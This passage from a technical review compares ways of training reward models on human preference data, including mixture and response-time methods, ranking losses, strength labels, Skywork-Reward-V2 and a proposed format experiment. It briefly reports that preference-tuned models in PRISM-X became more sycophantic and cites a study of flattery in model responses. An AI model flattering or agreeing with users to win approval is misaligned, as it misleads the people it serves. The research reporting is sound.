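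Other methods try to make up for missing information with a richer model. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) borrow the mixed logit but let only the strength of preferences vary. They multiply a single reward gap by a random positive number and learn that number's distribution while training the language model. They report that overall performance improved by 11.2 points for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. On PRISM, the method also increased the average preference margin across demographic groups. This margin is the difference in log probability between the preferred and rejected responses. A lower preference strength can increase it by letting the language model move further from its starting point, so a larger margin doesn't prove that the method has captured differences between people.

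Because the multiplier is always positive, everyone in the model prefers the same response and only the strength differs. A 50–50 split therefore gives equal rewards, whether raters are polarised or indifferent. A mixed logit in which the direction also varies can represent a polarised panel, but if each rater compares only one pair, its estimate of how preferences vary between raters depends on the distribution the researcher assumes. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne and Polak, 2025) trains several expert models and learns how to weight them for each input, but it has the same limit. Such a mixture may predict pooled answers well even if its experts don't correspond to groups of raters.

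Response times can show how strong preferences are without identifying any rater. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence fluctuates randomly while drifting towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap v, and the person chooses when it reaches a boundary at b or −b. The probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), so choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Stronger preferences also lead to faster decisions. With b = 1, raters who choose their favourite 98% of the time take about half as long on average as indifferent raters.

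Their estimator multiplies each choice, coded as 1 or −1, by a weight that is large for quick decisions and close to zero for very slow ones. The average of these products converges on the average utility gap, even if every rater is anonymous and answers only once. The method also estimates the unknown boundary from the response times. In simulations, and on data from people choosing between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, its results were close to those of a version given the boundary. Estimates from choices alone remained biased even with more data.

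This is harder to apply to text because raters have to read before they decide. The basic model covers only decision time, but a rater may read for two minutes and decide in seconds. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for time not spent deciding, but reading time varies with reply length and the reader's speed. The method also assumes that all raters share one boundary, although careful people may wait for more evidence than hurried ones. Paid raters who click quickly without reading would be especially harmful, because the estimator would treat their answers as the strongest preferences in the dataset.

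Developers could instead ask how much better the preferred response is. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, examine when such labels can distinguish a small utility gap from noisy answers. One pair of responses per prompt would not be enough to do this, even if each label corresponded to a known utility gap, and most prompts in their training data had only one pair. Comparing raters would also require assuming that "much better" means the same thing to all of them, which is as strong an assumption as a shared decision boundary.

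## What reward models gain from richer answers

A developer who has collected best-of-four choices or rankings has to turn them into a training loss. Some losses discard most of what the raters reported, and others make assumptions about raters that may not hold. Several teams have compared losses or tried longer rankings, but a model did the labelling in most of their experiments.

### Five ways to train on a ranking

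Suppose a rater ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D. The last column of the table shows how much of the ranking's information each loss keeps if the responses are almost equally good and raters follow the Plackett-Luce model.

| Loss | What it uses | What it discards or assumes | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on all implied pairs | Six pairs, from A over B to C over D | Treats the six verdicts as independent | 94% |
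| Bradley-Terry on best against worst | A over D | Discards B and C | 88% |
| Multinomial logit on the best | A chosen from four | Discards the order of B, C and D, and assumes IIA | 39% |
| Full Plackett-Luce | A from four, B from three, C from two | Assumes IIA at every place | 100% |
| Mallows-type | The order, or its top places | Ignores the size of gaps, and assumes one central order | Not comparable |

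Tang and Feng note that many academic studies score several responses and keep only the best and the worst. This loses little information when the responses are close in quality, because chance rarely moves a better response from one end of the ranking to the other. For the same reason, the fitted utility gaps come out about 1.8 times too large with four responses and 2.1 times too large with five. A constant factor does no harm, but mixing set sizes puts different prompts on different scales. If the four utilities are further apart, at 3, 2, 1 and 0, the best-against-worst pair keeps less than a fifth of the information, because its result is nearly always predictable.

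The Mallows model assumes one central order of responses for each prompt, and other orders are less likely the further they are from it. In the version that Tang and Feng use, the chance that a rater picks a response depends only on how many others in the set rank above it in the central order. Each higher-ranked response multiplies that chance by φ, a number between 0 and 1. With φ at 0.5, raters choosing from four responses pick them 53%, 27%, 13% and 7% of the time, from best to worst. Raters choosing between two responses pick the better one 67% of the time, whether it is slightly better or vastly better.

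Tang and Feng smooth this loss so that a network can train on it. When an answer is surprising, with the model scoring the chosen response 3 below the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry gradient is 0.95, close to its maximum of 1, while the smoothed Mallows gradient is 0.05 before multiplying by a weight that depends on φ. A careless answer therefore does less damage, but a minority of raters who firmly disagree with the majority also have less influence.

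Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, question whether a reward model needs a choice model. They argue that it only has to put responses in the right order, and propose an ordinary classifier that predicts whether each response won or lost its comparison. The right order is enough for a developer who generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. But under the usual RLHF objective, the size of the gaps between rewards also matters. With β at 1, if a reward model preserved the order but shrank a gap from 3 to 1.2, training would multiply the odds of the better response by 3.3 instead of 20.

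### What developers ask people to do

For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then split each ranking into all the pairs it implied. When OpenAI shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text up to eight times per pass. OpenAI fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch, so the model scored each response only once per pass.

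Starling, a chat model that Berkeley researchers released in 2023, is the best-known use of the full Plackett-Luce loss. Its reward model learned from rankings of seven responses, using the K-wise loss that Zhu and colleagues had analysed. GPT-4 produced the rankings, so Starling shows that the loss works at scale but not that people can rank seven responses reliably.

Pairs have since become the norm. Lambert describes the most common format as a scale on which the rater says which response is better and by how much. He also warns that data collection is among the most opaque parts of RLHF, since as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. But comparing four images takes much less time than reading four essays, and companies that make image generators, such as Midjourney, show users several results and train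 on the one they select.

A few recent human datasets use larger sets.

| Dataset | Responses shown | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Two | Rated each, then chose one and said how much better it was |
| PRISM, opening turn | Up to four, from different models | Rated each on a slider |
| PRISM, later turns | Two, from the same model | Rated each on a slider |
| Community Alignment | Four | Chose the best |
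| PRISM-X | Four, from different models | Chose the best opening response, then ranked and rated whole conversations |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 participants. It kept responses under 50 words, partly to limit fatigue, so four of them took less reading than one ordinary answer. PRISM contains questions with four responses and questions with two, but it can't show which format works better, because the two-response questions came later in the conversation and compared samples from the model the participant had already rated highest.

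Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. At least 10 people judged each of more than 2,500 of its prompts, which makes the dataset useful for studying disagreement. Researchers may still convert its answers to pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which studies flattery and agreement in model responses, splits each choice among four responses into three pairs, turning 3,144 English examples into 9,432 comparisons. The chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of these pairs, but it was the single most agreeable of the four in only 4.8% of the original choices. These percentages measure different things, so a figure from split choices isn't comparable with one from whole sets.

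*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people like the results of such conversions. Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on pairs taken from PRISM. One was adapted to each participant and the other was trained on everybody's data. Two years after the original study, 530 of the participants talked to both without knowing which was which. They preferred both tuned versions to the untuned model and to a model given a description of the participant in its prompt. Adapting to the individual added little. The tuned models also became wordier and more sycophantic, so short-term preference may not be the right measure of success. Kirk and colleagues did not train a version with a ranking loss, so their experiment can't show what was lost by converting the data to pairs.

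PRISM-X contains picks, rankings and ratings from the same people. The rankings and ratings cover the same conversations, so researchers can compare those two formats directly. The picks cover only the opening responses, and someone may reasonably change their mind after five more turns.

### A test of ranked-choice losses

Tang and Feng introduced Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO) in October 2025. It extends DPO to other choice models, and they tested it with the multinomial logit and the Mallows model.

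The model being trained wrote five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored and ranked the responses. Tang and Feng then trained on different parts of the same rankings. The table gives results for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as the percentage of test questions on which a judge model preferred Llama's answer to a reference answer. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are two standard sets of test questions, and the length-controlled figure corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

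| Choice model | Part of the ranking used | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit (DPO) | Best against worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Logit | Best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Logit | Top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows | Best against worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
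| Mallows | Best of five | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Mallows | Top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

Tang and Feng conclude that richer feedback leads to better models. On AlpacaEval 2, moving from DPO to the top two with the Mallows loss raises the win rate by 12.8 points. But the length-controlled gain is only 0.7 points, which suggests much of the improvement came from longer answers. SimPO, an existing pairwise method, had the highest length-controlled score, at 44.2. Tang and Feng's main comparison is with another pairwise method, IPO, because they count DPO and SimPO as special cases of their own framework.

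The choice of judge also matters. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the Mallows loss on single pairs gave the best result, though the confidence intervals overlap. On two other base models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the top-two Mallows method beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2. However, it lost to DPO on Gemma-2-9B after length control, and to SimPO on Arena-Hard for Mistral-7B.

With the Mallows loss, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell as training used more of the ranking. It was 51.2% for the best of five, 53.0% for the top two, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the full order. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the true rates may not differ. Tang and Feng suggest that lower places could add noise or burden annotators. Annotator burden can't explain these results, however, because the rankings came from a reward model that scored each response separately.

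In one comparison, splitting each top-two answer into its seven implied pairs and running DPO on all of them gave a length-controlled win rate of 33.0%, compared with 40.1% for the matching logit loss. Training also took 11.5 hours instead of 3.5. Theory predicts that splitting loses only a little precision, so the gap in win rate probably has another cause. The best response appears in four of the seven pairs, and the network may have overfitted to it, as InstructGPT's reward model did before OpenAI changed the batches.

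The source of the labels also limits what the experiment can show about question formats. The reward model gave each response one number, so the rankings contain no fatigue, attraction effects or disagreement. The "pairwise" condition also required someone to examine all five responses to find the best and the worst, so it didn't test a question about two responses. Tang and Feng therefore compared ways of training on one set of rankings. Their results can help a developer who already has rankings, but they don't show whether to ask people for rankings.

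### One ranking request or several pair requests

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, from August 2026, varies the question put to the rater. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judged which snapshots from the robot's attempts showed more progress. A reward model learned from these judgements, and the robot learned from the reward model.

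In each of 182 rounds, the labelling model received four pairs of images or four sets of three, four or five. A second pairwise method used two requests per pair, one to analyse the images and one to choose between them. The table shows the trained robot's success rate, averaged over five runs.

| Feedback in each round | Requests | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairs | 4 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
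| Four pairs, with analysis first | 8 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Four rankings of four, Plackett-Luce loss | 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Four rankings of four, split into pairs | 4 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| One ranking of three, Plackett-Luce loss | 1 | 49% | Not tested | Not tested |

If the images were about equally good and the labeller followed Plackett-Luce, a ranking of four would carry 3.8 times as much information as a pair. The robot's success rates show little of this advantage. On the drawer task, rankings had little room to improve on pairs, because even a robot trained on the simulator's true reward succeeded only 86% of the time. On the other two tasks, rankings did slightly better than pairs, but the standard errors range from 8 to 21 points.

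Replacing four pairs with one ranking of three cut the number of requests over the whole run from 728 to 182, and success on the drawer task fell from 89% to 49%. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), because individual runs with one ranking per round ranged from 0% to 85%. The theory predicts some decline, because one ranking of three carries 1.2 units of information, compared with 2.0 for four pairs.

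The experiment also compared the Plackett-Luce loss with splitting the same rankings into pairs. Across three tasks and three set sizes, splitting gave the higher average in six of nine comparisons. The only significant difference favoured Plackett-Luce, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. This fits the small disadvantage of splitting that Zhu and colleagues' formula implies, though with five runs per condition the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

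Making fewer calls to a model saves money when a developer pays for each one, but human raters still have to read every response.

### What preference strength adds

Raters can also give richer answers without seeing more responses, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, where they label how strongly they prefer one response over another. Wang and colleagues used these labels and the annotators' ratings to compare reward models trained on the same prompts and responses.

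They tried two ways of using the strength label m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The margin loss asks for a gap that exceeds m:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m, the rated strength of the preference, so a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better". Suppose 60 annotators find a blunt reply slightly better than a cautious one, and 40 find the cautious one much better. A reward model trained with the ordinary loss would score the blunt reply higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41, while one trained with the scaled loss would score the cautious reply higher by ln(120/60), or 0.69.

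All the reward models started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The scores are accuracies on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons, and on Chat-Hard, the subset where both responses are fairly good.

| Training | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Choices, direction only | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Choices, strength as a margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Choices, scaled by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
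| Helpfulness ratings, by regression | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Ratings, then choices by direction only | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Ratings, then choices scaled by strength | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and choices work about equally well if the loss uses everything the annotators reported. Once a model had learned from ratings, adding choices improved it only when the loss scaled them by strength of preference. After a final adjustment, the combined model scored 94.1 on the benchmark, the highest of more than 140 reward models in October 2024.

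The differences are about one point, close to what sampling error could produce on a benchmark of this size. The annotators had also just rated both responses, so their strength labels may partly repeat the ratings. Wang and colleagues also removed much of the disagreement before training. Each pair had three to five annotators, and they averaged the three most similar answers. They then removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Dropping the least consistent answers necessarily raised agreement (Cohen's kappa, weighted so that large disagreements count more), which went from 0.49 to 0.88. The scaled loss might do worse on unfiltered answers, where one annotator's "much better" could outweigh two annotators' slight preference for the other response.

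### How far pairs alone can go

*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the best argument for keeping pairwise comparisons. It trained eight reward models using only the Bradley-Terry loss, on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. In 2025 the 8-billion-parameter model led all open reward models on seven benchmarks, with an average of 85.8. The best earlier open model in the comparison averaged 73.8 with nearly nine times as many parameters. Some of these benchmarks require picking the best of several responses, so a reward model can learn to do this after training only on pairs.

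Better labels explain much of the improvement. Adding 12 million unselected pairs to an early version raised the scores almost not at all, while adding selected pairs kept raising them. In a separate test, the same annotators relabelled comparable sets of pairs under different conditions.

| What annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No relabelling | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
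| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

Helping people judge pairs well therefore added 2.8 points compared with showing them only the pair. By contrast, among reward models built on Gemma-2-27B, every variant with a modified loss had a lower average than the original. The developers warn that this may not hold for other models.

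Models supplied most of the labels, and people checked a small part. The project's success shows that pairs are enough to train a strong reward model when they are plentiful and carefully selected. It didn't try larger choice sets, so we don't know whether rankings would reach the same quality with fewer hours of human work. Training with a pairwise loss also doesn't mean that raters compared pairs. UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, began as ratings of several responses, and developers later paired the highest-rated one with a lower-rated one.

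### An experiment that would isolate the format

None of these studies gives people the same prompts and paid time, randomly assigns the question format, and tests the resulting reward models on new human choices. Such an experiment could compare five formats: pairs, pairs with a strength label, pick-one of four, best-worst of four, and rankings of four.

Each prompt would have four responses. Some formats would show all four together, and the pair formats would split them into two pairs, so every format would cover the same text. Each rater would work in all five formats, in random order and on different prompts, so that careful raters would not be concentrated in one group. Each block should last a fixed time rather than a fixed number of questions. Then, if ranking four responses takes more than twice as long as judging a pair, the ranking format would yield fewer answers.

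If responses are 300 words long and raters read 240 words a minute, 600 hours would yield at most 14,400 answers about pairs or 7,200 answers about sets of four. The second figure is roughly the size of HelpSteer2-Preference. Half of the prompts should have ordinary samples from one model and half should have deliberately varied responses, because near-duplicates hurt pick-one questions most.

The developer would train the same base model on each format's answers. For rankings and best-worst answers, the developer should train one model with the full likelihood and another with the answers split into pairs, since otherwise a poor result caused by the loss function could be blamed on the format. To measure how much the results vary by chance, the developer could divide the raters into five groups and train a separate reward model on each group's answers.

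The test choices should come from raters and prompts that are not in the training data, and should include both pair and pick-one questions. A model trained on one format may predict that format best, and testing on pairs alone would hide this. If two reward models disagree on 15% of the test questions, the developer needs about 6,000 test answers for a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy to be twice its standard error, and about 1,500 for a two-point difference.

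The experiment would take about 3,750 hours, with 600 hours for each of the five formats and the rest for 6,000 test answers of each kind. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, the raters would cost about £45,000. Specialists would cost more, but Lambert gives $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract for preference data, so a company that regularly buys such data could run the experiment for much less than it spends on one contract.
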